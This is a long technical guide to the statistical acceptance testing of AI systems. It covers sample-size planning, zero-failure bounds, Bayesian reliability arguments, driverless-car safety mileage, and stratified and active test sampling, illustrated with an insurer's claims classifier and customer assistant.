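A requirement on a single metric can be easy to meet. For example, a fraud detector that flags every payment has 100% recall, so a minimum recall also needs a limit on false alarms. Lavazza and Morasca compare this to medical testing, where a device for detecting a pathogen must exceed a minimum on each of two metrics.

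Improving one of the two metrics usually worsens the other. Many classifiers give each case a score and flag those above a cut-off, so lowering the cut-off finds more fraud but also raises more false alarms. ISO/IEC TS 25058 recommends choosing this cut-off together with the business users. People call both the cut-off and the specification limit a "threshold", but the cut-off is a setting inside the system. The team has to settle it before the final test.

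If a system must meet every limit to be released, the team can test each limit at the 5% level without adjusting for the number of tests. A system that misses a limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that limit, so its chance of being released is also at most 5%. However, good systems fail more often when they must pass every test. A system with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests has only a 59% chance of passing all five, which is a reason to keep the list of limits short.

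Setting a separate limit for each stratum, or subgroup of inputs, prevents strong results on common cases from hiding weak ones elsewhere. TS 25058 recommends testing on known groups to detect bias, and the cost formula can give each group its own limit. If a wrong decision costs €36 on a car claim and €76 on a home claim, the classifier must be right on at least 90% of car claims and 95% of home claims. In the earlier example, it was right on 380 of 400 car claims (95%) and 80 of 100 home claims (80%), so the insurer could release it for car claims and leave home claims to the handlers.

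That option needs planning because the team releases whatever passes. Suppose it divides the claims into ten kinds, the classifier is exactly at the limit on all of them, and each test has a 5% risk of passing it by luck. The chance that at least one kind passes is then about 40%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed risk by the number of tests, giving 0.5% for each kind of claim. The team would then need many more test cases per kind, so it should separate only the kinds it would treat differently.

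### When nobody can name a limit

Some projects begin with data and no stated need. Lavazza and Morasca describe a typical request from industry, in which a company has years of records from a machine and wants an AI system that "improves operations". Improvement might mean shorter set-up times, better products or lower energy use. The company can reasonably ask only for improvements that the data turn out to support.

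In other projects the task is clear but nobody has set a required score, as with the team in the previous section that measured "groundedness". People who cannot name a percentage can often answer a more concrete question. A claims manager may have no view on recall but know how many needless investigations they would accept to catch one doubtful claim. If the answer is five, a missed claim costs about five times as much as a false alarm, and the team can use that ratio to begin a cost calculation. For written replies, the team can show stakeholders a few dozen real outputs and ask which ones they would have sent. Their answers help define a right answer, and the manager can then estimate what a bad reply costs.

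A limited trial with human review can also supply the missing costs. However, a team that sees a score of 87% before setting its limit may then decide that 85% is enough. To avoid this, the team can explore on one set of cases, write down the limit, and run the deciding test on fresh cases. TS 25058 similarly recommends a last round of testing on new data after the team has chosen its model.

### What standards and law supply

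General standards for AI help more with methods than with numbers. TS 25058 gives no exact measurements or thresholds because these "vary depending on the nature of each system".

ISO/IEC TS 4213 is more statistical. It sets out a five-step process, from choosing the task and the metric to reporting the results, and requires test data that represent the intended use. Its opening clauses set no minimum score or confidence level. The contents list, which also appears in Standards Australia's identical edition, *SA TS ISO/IEC 4213* (2023), names several significance tests: the paired t-test, analysis of variance, and the Kruskal-Wallis, chi-squared, Wilcoxon, Fisher and McNemar tests. It also names two corrections for running many tests at once, including Bonferroni's. Most of these tests compare models or groups. No heading names a test of one system's rate against a fixed minimum, although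 a team could adapt the chi-squared test for that.

ISO/IEC registered the draft of a replacement, a full international standard, on 29 May 2026. It has widened the standard's scope from classification to include regression, clustering and recommendation.

One published method does turn the standards into a pass rule. Oviedo Lama, Rodríguez Monje and Piattini Velthuis, in *Entorno para la Evaluación de la Adecuación Funcional en Sistemas IA*, published in 2024, run each test case many times and pass a requirement if the share of right results is at or above the limit in its specification. They choose the number of runs with the formula

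n = Z² × p × q / e²

Here e is the margin of error the evaluator will accept, Z is the matching value from the normal distribution (1.96 for 95% confidence), and p and q are both 0.5 because nobody knows the true rate in advance. A margin of five percentage points gives 385 runs. Once the runs are complete, however, the evaluator compares the raw score with the limit and ignores the margin, so a system whose true rate is exactly at the limit passes about half the time. Albertini and colleagues use a capability index so that the verdict takes the uncertainty into account.

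*Towards Quality Assessment of AI Systems*, a 2025 case study by Oviedo Lama, Guerrero Sosa and colleagues, shows the effect. They began with three candidate systems. Two had a required accuracy of more than 60%, and the third, which assessed people's skills from videos, had no required value. They evaluated one of the first two, which predicts changes in electricity consumption for different types of customer. After more than 300 runs of each of its two test cases, its accuracy was "slightly higher" than 60%. Its measured accuracy would have had to be about 65% to show that its true accuracy was above 60%, with a 5% risk of wrongly concluding this. It still received 100 out of 100 for functional correctness, because that score is based on the share of requirements the system meets, not how often its predictions are right. Even after a second round of 338 runs per test case, the tests had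 exercised only 41% of the system's rules. They recorded that weakness under a different heading, the completeness of the tests.

In August 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, which offers a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organization's own objectives. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October. The framework has no standard list of tests that every system must pass, as the risk consultant Marks explains in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (2026). Similarly, NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document*, on an earlier evaluation programme, states that NIST "does not define measurement thresholds". Marks also notes that the draft warns about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good one once people aim for it. Specification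 limits are vulnerable to this because developers who know the limit and the test cases can tune a system until it passes.

The European Union's AI Act makes accuracy a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, which include systems for certain listed uses, such as recruitment, and safety components of regulated products. The European Commission's *Article 15* text requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", and their instructions for use must state the level and the metric. The article sets no minimum accuracy, confidence level or number of test cases, so a provider could apparently declare 92% without saying whether it tested 50 cases or 5,000. The Commission's *Recital 74* page adds that the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

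Article 9 comes closer to a statistical requirement. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, providers must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its purpose (European Commission, *Article 9*). Writing down a specification limit and an allowed risk before the test would be a natural way to comply, but the article gives no values for the limit or the risk.

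These requirements do not bind providers yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, states that they will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the supporting technical standards were late. By October, only the quality management standard had been published.

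CEN/CENELEC's planned standard on accuracy, *AI trustworthiness framework*, is still in development. DIN, the German standards body, opened its own project for it only in August 2026. The standard is meant for AI systems in every sector, so it is unlikely to contain a single minimum rate that the insurer could copy.

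## Working out how many test cases are needed

With only 500 test claims, the insurer's team was more likely than not to hold back a classifier that is right 92% of the time. The team could have discovered this before drawing the sample by calculating how many claims it needed.

### The planning formula

The calculation starts from the limit, p₀; the significance level, which is the allowed risk of releasing a bad system (here 5%); and p₁, a true rate above the limit at which the team would want the system to pass. The power of the test is the chance that a system with true rate p₁ passes. Planners usually aim for 80% power, which means accepting a 20% chance of holding back such a system.

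The pass mark has to lie between p₀ and p₁. It must be high enough that a system exactly at the limit reaches it only 5% of the time, and low enough that a system at p₁ reaches it 80% of the time. Scores from repeated tests scatter around the true rate p in roughly a bell-shaped normal curve, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). On that curve, the pass mark must be 1.645 standard deviations above p₀ and 0.842 below p₁. The two distances together make up the gap between p₀ and p₁, and solving for n gives

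n = [ (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

For the classifier, with a limit of 90% and a true rate of 92%, the square roots are 0.3 and 0.271:

n = [ (1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.271) / 0.02 ]² ≈ 1,300

With 1,300 cases, the pass mark is 1,189 right answers, or about 91.5%. Using the normal curve slightly overstates the power. An exact calculation gives 78%, and the team would need about 1,350 cases to reach 80%.

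The number of cases depends mostly on the gap between the true rate and the limit, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number:

| True rate (limit 90%) | Cases for 80% power | Cases for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 180 | 240 |
| 94% | 300 | 400 |
| 93% | 560 | 750 |
| 92% | 1,300 | 1,770 |
| 91% | 5,400 | 7,400 |
| 90.5% | 21,900 | 30,200 |

A team with a fixed budget can solve the formula for the true rate instead of the number of cases. With 500 cases, the test has 80% power only if the true rate is at least a little over 93%.

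The tests in the last rows of the table may not be worth paying for. Suppose a senior handler costs €60 an hour and takes three minutes to judge a claim. Judging 1,300 claims then costs €3,900, and judging 5,400 costs €16,200. Under the cost figures in the previous section, a classifier that is right 91% of the time gains the insurer €4,000 on 10,000 claims. Unless the insurer handles far more claims than that, it would do better to improve the classifier than to prove that the classifier is barely good enough.

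A common mistake is to plan for significance but not for power. Without the 0.842 term, the formula gives about 610 cases, and with that many, a classifier at 92% would fail the test half the time.

For recall, n is the number of cases of the important kind, not the size of the whole test set. The fraud detector described earlier needed a recall of at least 98%. If its true recall were 99%, the team would need roughly 1,000 fraudulent payments to show that it was above 98%. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a random sample would need about a million payments to include that many frauds. All these figures assume fresh cases, and a team that reuses a test set needs more.

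### When almost no failures are acceptable

Some requirements concern failures that should hardly ever happen. Suppose a requirement allows an assistant to reveal one customer's details to another in at most one reply in 1,000. A good assistant will probably produce no such failure in a test of ordinary size, so the team has to decide how strongly a test with no failures shows that the assistant meets the requirement.

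If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent cases all come out right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A test of 300 cases with no failures supports a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, but no stronger claim.

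The same reasoning, extended to tests with one or two failures, gives these numbers of cases:

| Failure rate to rule out | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

The team should decide before the test how many failures it will allow. If one case fails in a planned run of 3,000, the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.16%, and the assistant does not pass. If the team then ran another 1,700 cases and applied the second column, an assistant whose true failure rate is exactly 0.1% would have two chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing would be about 7.6% instead of 5%.

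Fixing the fault doesn't make the plan valid again either, because the cases that passed were run on the old version and the repair may have introduced a new fault.

Allowing no failures keeps the test small, but good systems often fail it. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a failure. Even at 0.01%, a tenth of the permitted rate, it fails the test about a quarter of the time. Good systems are less likely to fail the larger tests in the other columns.

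The rule also assumes that the test cases are independent. Ten light rewordings of one customer's letter are closer to one case than to ten, because an assistant that handles the first correctly will probably handle the rest.

### Where testing alone runs out

Safety-critical software can be allowed so few failures that testing for them would take impractically long. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Its mean time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see a single failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

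They then examined two apparent ways round the problem. The first is to fix each fault as it appears and project the falling failure rate forwards. In one experimental program, removing six bugs cut the failure probability per input from 0.98 to below 0.001. Even if that trend continued perfectly, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

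The second is redundancy. If three separately written programs vote on each answer and each fails independently once in a million inputs, the vote will be wrong only about three times in a trillion. But programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident errors than independence would predict. A team that has a second AI model check the first therefore can't just multiply the two error rates. It has to measure how often both models are wrong at once, which takes a very large number of test cases when such failures are very rare.

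Butler and Finelli allow one exception. A system that receives inputs slowly in use but runs quickly in tests may be testable to a very high standard. Their example receives one input a day in use and takes a tenth of a second per test, so testing it takes 1.3 years. The claims classifier is closer to this case than to an aircraft, because it can process years of stored claims in an afternoon. But Butler and Finelli also point out that testers must determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. If a person needs two minutes to judge a reply, 30,000 replies take 1,000 hours.

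Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If an observer starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate and sees it run for a time t without failing, they should expect a 50:50 chance that it runs for another t without failing. To expect the same chance of a billion failure-free hours, they would first need to see the system run for a billion hours without failing.

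They suggest designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on the software that heavily. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry at the time told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further protection. By the rule of three, demonstrating a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, which is near the limit of what most AI teams could judge by hand.

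### What driverless mileage now supports

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the zero-failure rule to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Showing that a fleet was 20% safer than human drivers, with 80% power, would take about 11 billion miles. Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles by 2016.

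Commercial fleets are now large enough to provide much of this mileage. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 220.6 million miles with no human driver by March 2026. It reported a total of 270 million in a post dated 24 September (Waymo, 2026).

For crashes that cause injuries, this is plenty. Waymo compares its record with that of human drivers in the same areas, adjusting for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Up to March, it reported 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 94% fewer with a serious injury or a death. The second figure implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 50. If the human figure is taken as exact, the 95% interval around the three crashes runs from 0.6 to 8.8, and even the upper end would be an 82% reduction. Small samples are enough to detect large differences, as the planning table for the classifier would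 suggest.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, an independent study from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found a smaller but still large difference on a broader measure, crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They read the narrative reports of Waymo's crashes to judge which ones qualified, and put the rate of such crashes 68% below that of human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. The comparison depends on those judgements, and Teoh and colleagues say that reading every narrative is unsustainable as fleets grow.

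The US had 1.20 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, according to *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who all work for Waymo. At that rate, the zero-failure rule requires 250 million miles without a death. Waymo's fleet has now driven more than that, but the requirement rises to about 395 million miles with one death and about 525 million with two. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because, it says, its mileage is still too small for a statistically significant result.

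A very safe fleet could fail the zero-failure test here too. Even if Waymo's cars had a death rate 80% below the human rate, they would have only a 55% chance of covering the required distance without a death.

Waymo also combines miles from all its software versions, because splitting them would reduce the statistical power of the comparison. The combined record is good evidence of how the company's cars have performed so far, but it is indirect evidence about a new version. Waymo uses a separate safety process to decide whether a new version is ready.

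This distinction was central to an exchange on a system-safety mailing list in December 2025. The software researcher Derek Jones called Kalra and Paddock's timescales silly, since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify mass operation before it begins, rather than whether a large fleet has turned out to be safe. Jones is right that a large fleet can accumulate the miles quickly, but the public bears the risk while it does so.

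Most companies have not published enough mileage data for anyone to calculate even their past crash rates. US rules require them to report crashes but not mileage, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* points out.

### Counting what the team already believed

The methods described so far use only the test results, but teams usually know more. They may have seen earlier versions perform well or built in safeguards against a particular failure. Teams can use Bayesian statistics to include this knowledge. Before the test, the team expresses its belief about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and then updates it with the results.

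In Littlewood and Strigini's version, one parameter of the prior acts like hours of testing already completed. For an assistant, a prior equivalent to 2,000 clean cases would leave only 1,000 to run in a plan for 3,000. A prior that treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely reduces the number only slightly. With that prior, the team needs 298 clean cases to be 95% sure that the rate is below 1%, compared with 299 by the exact zero-failure calculation.

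Few people can honestly specify a whole prior distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only partial beliefs from the assessor, then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the most pessimistic conclusion (*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 2020).

Suppose the assistant's failure rate must be no higher than b = 0.1%. Before the test, the team has confidence θ that safeguards keep it at or below ε = 0.01%, and will say nothing more. The most pessimistic prior puts all of θ at exactly 0.01% and the rest just above 0.1%, where an unacceptable assistant is hardest to expose. After n clean cases, the team's confidence that the assistant meets its requirement is at least

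θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

The number of clean cases needed to reach 95% confidence depends heavily on θ:

| Confidence before the test (θ) | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,730 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

The rule of three gives 3,000 test cases, so the Bayesian method doesn't reduce the number needed for a team that starts with a 50% belief that the assistant is good. The rule of three limits how often bad systems pass, while the Bayesian figure is the probability that this assistant is good, given what the team believed before testing.

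A failure during the test lowers confidence far more here, all the way to zero. Under the most pessimistic prior, the assistant could be good enough only if it never failed, and the failure rules that out. To avoid this, the assessor has to add another belief, such as a minimum plausible failure rate.

Researchers have extended the method. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop the assumption of independence by letting the chance of a failure depend on whether the previous run failed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work that reuses evidence from before a vehicle's software changed, and preliminary work on classifiers. Some of these methods benefit greatly from a prior belief that the software may contain no faults. A team with an AI component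 can rarely assume this, because some wrong outputs are normal.

The main objection is that the prior can determine the whole conclusion. In the last row of the table, a team that is 95% confident beforehand needs no test. Strigini, who helped develop this line of work, accepts that confidence after safe operation "depends heavily" on confidence before it. He defends the approach as more realistic than considering only the miles driven, since nobody would build a vehicle without precautions that justify some initial confidence. The approach also makes the team's assumption explicit, so others can challenge it.

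The challenge is hard to answer for very low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded all n times it was used, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If three earlier assistants had all met the 0.01% failure rate, the team could therefore be 80% confident that a fourth would too, provided it was built in much the same way. With eight earlier assistants, the team could be 90% confident in the next. But to know that the earlier assistants had met that rate, the team would have needed about 30,000 test cases without a failure from each.

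## Choosing test cases that represent real use

The sample sizes in the previous section assume that every input the system will receive has an equal chance of becoming a test case. When that isn't true, as with the car and home claims earlier, a larger test makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct its bias.

Suppose 90% of the letters to the insurer's assistant are routine and 10% are hard. The assistant answers 96% of the routine letters and 70% of the hard ones correctly, so its operational correctness is 0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 70% = 93.4%. A team that wants to test both kinds thoroughly might collect 5,000 letters of each and count the right answers. It would get about 83%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 82.3% to 83.7%. If the requirement were 90%, the team would hold back an assistant that meets it, despite having used 10,000 test cases. A test set of only routine letters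 would overestimate the assistant's correctness, at about 96%.

The team can still get the right figure from the 10,000 judged replies by weighting each kind of letter by its share of real letters, but it has to know those shares.

### Building an operational profile

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) notes that testing against an operational profile is established practice for conventional software and that industry standards support it. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives an example of how much the profile can matter. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. It would be right about 87% of the time for a user with nine tasks like the first test for every one like the second, and about 59% of the time if that ratio were reversed.

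The best source for a profile is a log of what the system, or the people it will replace, received. The insurer would first decide what counts as one input, such as a single letter or a whole exchange. It would then take a full year of letters, since a log from one stormy month would contain too many storm claims. Next it would sort them by features that might affect whether a reply is right, such as the type of claim, the language and the length. Each group's weight is its share of the letters. Sorting a letter is much quicker than judging a reply to it, so the team can sort far more letters than it tests.

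Logs have gaps. If the team uses only claims with a settled outcome, it leaves out disputed claims that are still open, which are probably harder. Zhao also warns that users give feedback selectively and that privacy rules can make some records unavailable.

*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes building a test set from about 100,000 monthly queries to a company's internal language-model platform. The researchers measured how much the test set differed from real traffic under each method of choosing queries, with 0 meaning an identical mix. Random selection scored 0.001 for the mix of applications that sent the queries. Repeatedly picking the query least like those already chosen scored 0.683, because it favoured unusual requests over common ones.

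Random selection had a drawback too, because applications reuse the same templates and it therefore picked many near-identical queries. This does not bias the estimated rate, since the traffic is itself repetitive, but it wastes labelling effort. Tsymboi and colleagues instead grouped queries by template and chose from each group in proportion to the square root of its size, which scored 0.281. A template with 10,000 queries then gets only ten times as many test cases as one with 100. A team using this method has to weight the results to estimate correctness on real traffic.

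If there are no logs, people who know the work can estimate the shares. A claims manager may be confident, for example, that between 5% and 20% of letters are hard. Zhao recommends calculating the result at both ends of such a range. With the figures above, the assistant's overall rate would be between 90.8% and 94.7%. It would fall below 90% only if more than 23% of letters were hard, so the manager's rough estimate is enough here.

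A pilot can narrow the range. If 40 of 400 pilot letters are hard, the 95% interval for the share of hard letters is about 7% to 13%, and the overall rate is between about 92.5% and 94.1%, before allowing for uncertainty in the two accuracy figures. But the first profile is provisional, because pilot users are often staff or volunteers, and customers may write differently to a chatbot than to a person. Once the team has data from real use, it can update the weights and recalculate without judging the old replies again, provided the letters within each group have not changed much. Zhao suggests dating each profile, listing its gaps and checking whether it helps to predict results in later operation.

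### Random and stratified samples

In simple random sampling, the team numbers every letter in the log and picks the sample with a random number generator. The team can use the share of right answers as the estimate, without weights, because the sample differs from the traffic only by chance. The weakness is that a sample of 500 letters will include only about 50 hard ones. If the assistant gets 35 of those right, the interval for its accuracy on hard letters runs from 56% to 81%.

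In stratified sampling, the team decides how many cases to draw from each stratum and draws at random within it. The estimate is a weighted mean:

p̂ = Σ Wₕ p̂ₕ

Here Wₕ is the stratum's share of real traffic and p̂ₕ is the share of right answers in it. If the sample is a small part of the log, the variance of the estimate is

Σ Wₕ² p̂ₕ(1 − p̂ₕ) / nₕ

where nₕ is the number of cases drawn from the stratum. The square root of the variance is the standard error, and 1.96 standard errors on either side give an approximate 95% interval.

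The team can divide its 500 cases among the strata in several ways. Proportional allocation matches each stratum's share of the cases to its share of the traffic. Neyman allocation gives the overall estimate the smallest variance by making nₕ proportional to Wₕ√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)), so a stratum gets more cases if it is large or if its results vary a lot. Equal allocation gives the most precise estimate for the small stratum.

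| Design | Routine cases | Hard cases | Margin on the overall rate | Margin on the hard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 450 | about 50 | ±2.2 points | ±13 points |
| Proportional | 450 | 50 | ±2.1 points | ±13 points |
| Neyman | 397 | 103 | ±1.9 points | ±9 points |
| Equal | 250 | 250 | ±2.3 points | ±6 points |

Neyman allocation needs only about 400 cases to match the precision of a simple random sample of 500. The team has to guess each stratum's accuracy in advance, usually from a pilot, but a poor guess makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. Equal allocation barely reduces overall precision here and more than halves the margin of error on hard letters, so it is the better choice if the requirement sets a separate limit for them.

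### Oversampling rare cases and weighting them back

The same correction works case by case. If a design gives input i a probability πᵢ of entering the sample, each sampled case counts 1/πᵢ times. Statisticians call the weighted total the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. Suppose the insurer's log holds 45,000 routine letters and 5,000 hard ones, and the team tests 250 of each. Each routine case then counts 180 times and each hard one 20 times. If the system gets 240 routine cases and 175 hard ones right, the estimated total is 240 × 180 + 175 × 20 = 46,700 right answers out of 50,000, or 93.4%. The method requires every input to have a known, nonzero chance of selection.

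Without weights, the distortion can be very large when the important cases are rare. In *AMLworld-Compact*, Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026) built a small test set for money-laundering detectors from about a million synthetic transactions, of which 0.12% were illicit. They kept all 1,251 illicit transactions and sampled 2,502 legitimate ones. A program that flags everything has an F1 score of 50% on this set, but only 0.246% on the full data. The seven language models they tested scored between 41% and 51% without weights, but with weights they all scored about as badly as the program that flags everything.

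Estimates from a weighted sample are still uncertain. Nitarach and colleagues kept the legitimate transactions that earlier detectors had scored as most suspicious. Each of the other legitimate transactions in their sample represents about 470 on average, so a single false alarm among them changes the estimated number of false alarms by hundreds. When they evaluated a type of detector with this design that they had not used to choose the sample, the typical error in F1 was at most 2.6 points, compared with 4.4 to 7.4 points when they chose the legitimate transactions at random. The 95% intervals were still 27 to 55 points wide.

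They could also keep every illicit transaction because the data came with labels. A team with unlabelled claims doesn't know which are fraudulent, so it has to oversample on something it can see, such as the amount claimed or the classifier's score.

### Choosing which cases to label

Active testing takes this further by using a model to predict where the mistakes are. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, introduced the approach for situations in which inputs are plentiful but labels are expensive. A second model, called the surrogate, predicts the right answer for every unlabelled input. The method then tends to select inputs on which the surrogate expects the tested model to do badly. Since this makes the tested model look worse than it is, the estimate weights each result by

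1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1]

N is the number of available inputs, M is the number the team can label, and q is the probability, under the sampling design, of selecting the case chosen at step m. If all remaining inputs are equally likely to be selected, q is 1/(N − m + 1), every weight is 1, and the formula becomes an ordinary average. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) instead estimates the error from the surrogate's predictions on all the inputs and uses the labels to improve the surrogate.

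Software engineers developed similar methods for neural networks. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) introduced DeepEST, which searches operational data for likely mistakes while also estimating accuracy. *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) compared it with seven other designs on 11 networks. With 200 labels on images of handwritten digits, DeepEST found about 80 mistakes on average, against 15 for simple random sampling. However, its accuracy estimates were among the worst. Stratified sampling was among the three most precise designs in 22 of 24 comparisons, and simple random sampling was in 12.

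When a sampling design favors cases the system is likely to get wrong, confident mistakes cause much of the inaccuracy in the estimated error rate. Suppose a team draws 200 cases from 20,000. Under simple random sampling, each case represents 100 inputs. If the design makes confident predictions one-tenth as likely to be chosen, each one drawn represents 1,000 inputs, so a single confident mistake adds five percentage points to the estimated error rate.

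When mistakes are very rare and the model's confidence helps locate them, targeted sampling can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) divide cases into strata and, within each one, sample in proportion to a measure such as the model's uncertainty. On a digit classifier with a 1% error rate, 100 labels gave about the same precision as 900 random ones. On a credit-default model with a 19% error rate, the gain was closer to 40%. For a breast-cancer classifier, selecting by uncertainty without strata did slightly worse than random sampling.

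### Active testing for language models

In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) greatly reduced the computation the surrogate needs. They gave a language model a few labelled examples in its prompt and never retrained it. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters could guide the testing of a model ten times larger. On text-classification tasks, their estimates had 32% less error on average than estimates from random samples of the same size. The method did poorly on one combination of models and data, which they traced to wrong labels in the dataset. Their 95% intervals for the size of the error were also too narrow, containing the true value only 88% of the time. They measured a loss based on the probabilities the model assigns, so the 32% reduction may not apply to estimates of accuracy.

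The method does not transfer easily to models that write out their answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted it to such answers in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, but it did not beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks. They replaced the case-by-case weights with strata, grouping questions by how much a smaller model's ten answers to each question disagreed. They gave somewhat more labels to strata with more disagreement. This approach reduced the labels needed by an average of 22.9%.

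The allocation is cautious because, relative to its size, no stratum can get more than about 1.7 times as many labels as another, apart from rounding. All four benchmarks have answers that a program can check, so the saving is untested on open-ended work such as letters to customers.

Ordinary stratification provides much of the benefit of these methods. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, started with automatic scores for every output and a limited number of human labels. Their basic design sorts outputs into ten strata by score, samples each stratum in proportion to its size and takes the weighted mean of the human labels. On three datasets of human preferences, leaving out the score strata raised the squared error by 7% to 62%. Across 19 question-answering systems, a recent active method beat its own random-sampling control on 18 but the basic stratified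 design on only four.

They also tried giving more labels to strata where the automatic scores suggested more uncertainty. The effect ranged from a 49.5% reduction in squared error to a 71.7% increase. For the system with the largest increase, the automatic scores implied that the answers in the top stratum were almost certainly good, so the design cut that stratum's labels from 25 to 5. But people accepted only 77% of those answers. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that unequal allocation saves most when an LLM judge predicts human ratings well in some strata and poorly in others. A team needs some human labels to find out whether this is the case.

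Similar trade-offs arise when the expensive step is running the system. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, studied a data-analysis agent at Meta whose 519-question test takes about three hours. They used past runs to estimate how hard each question was, then checked how closely 200 questions could reproduce the full score:

| Way of choosing 200 questions | Average error |
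|---|---|
| At random | 1.79 points |
| Fixed set spread evenly over difficulty | 1.40 points |
| Best adaptive method, choosing each question from earlier results | 1.03 points |

Two methods that clustered similar questions did worse than random selection at this size, and a simpler adaptive method did worse than random with 75 questions or fewer. The company adopted the fixed set, which is easier to run and gives every version of the agent the same questions, whereas adaptive methods give each version a different test. All these figures measure how close each method came to the score on the full 519 questions. The company's analysts wrote those questions, so the full score may differ from the agent's success rate with users.

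Proportional sampling within a few strata is therefore a sensible default for a single release decision, with extra cases for any stratum that has its own limit. Active testing is worth the extra work mainly when labels are very expensive or mistakes are very rare, and only if the team has evidence that the model's confidence helps locate its mistakes.

### Common faults and their signs

Many test sets are convenience samples: whatever was easy to get, such as letters from one office or claims a colleague had already labelled. The usual sign is a mismatch with the log of real inputs, which the team can check without labels by comparing the two on type of input, length, date and source. A close match is reassuring but not conclusive, because the sample may differ in some way that nobody recorded.

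Leakage occurs when test cases, or near copies of them, are in the training data. Suppose a classifier is right on 88% of new claims, but 100 of its 500 test claims are copies of training claims and it gets all of those right. It will score about 90.4% and appear to meet a 90% requirement. Warning signs are a score that seems too good for the task and a clear drop in accuracy on newly collected cases. The drop alone doesn't prove leakage, because the new cases may be harder.

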